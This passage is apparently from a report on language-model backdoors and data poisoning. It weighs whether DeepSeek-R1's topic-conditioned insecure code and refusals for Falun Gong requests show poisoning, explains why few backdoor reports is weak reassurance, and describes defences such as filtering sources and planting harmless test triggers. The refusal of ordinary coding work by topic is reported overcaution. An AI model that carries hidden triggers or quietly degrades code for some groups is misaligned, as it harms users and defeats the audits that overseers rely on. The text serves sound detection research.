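### Why a trigger-like effect does not prove poisoning

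Even if the effect CrowdStrike reported is real, poisoning is only one possible cause. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose might have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad. That association could then have affected the code it wrote without anyone intending it.

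CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning sometimes described the group as sensitive and included a plan for the whole program before the model refused. This behavior is a conditional rule triggered by the topic, and the developer's ordinary training could easily have produced it.

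Small changes in wording can affect the security of a model's code even when they have nothing to do with politics. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from programming requests and found that some parts, and their positions, significantly affected how often open models wrote insecure code. The image classifiers in TrojAI also had triggers that nobody had planted.

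To show that poisoning caused the effect, investigators would need to find the responsible examples in the training data, or train a similar model without them and see the effect disappear. DeepSeek has released the model's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can do neither.

### When nobody reports a backdoor

People found these cases by searching public archives, inspecting links, testing suspicious subjects or, in one case, losing money. None was found because a benchmark score fell. None is a confirmed backdoor that someone deliberately planted in a widely used model.

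The less likely a search is to find an existing backdoor, the less reassuring a lack of reports should be. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor. If a search that would find 90% of backdoors finds nothing, that chance falls to about 1.1%, but if the search would find only 10% of them, it falls only to about 9.1%. TrojAI's last language-model results and the unsolved models in Jane Street's contest suggest that searches for unfamiliar triggers in large models are often closer to the second case.

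Backdoors in deployed systems may also go unreported because a victim never connects the harm to the model, or because a company that finds one prefers to fix it quietly. These possibilities are not evidence that such backdoors exist, but they mean that a lack of reports does not show that deployed systems are free of them.

Some developers have described precautions against poisoned data. The training data for TildeOpen, a multilingual open model, excludes websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. This works only for sources that someone has already identified.

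*Apertus* (2025) describes an open model whose developers added 50 harmless poisoned conversations to its pretraining data, each twice, to study whether the poisoned behaviour survives realistic post-training. They also published the data, so other researchers know exactly what to look for. Developers could also use planted examples to test their own auditors. A report that auditors found no hidden triggers in a new model would be much more informative if it also gave the share of planted triggers they had found.
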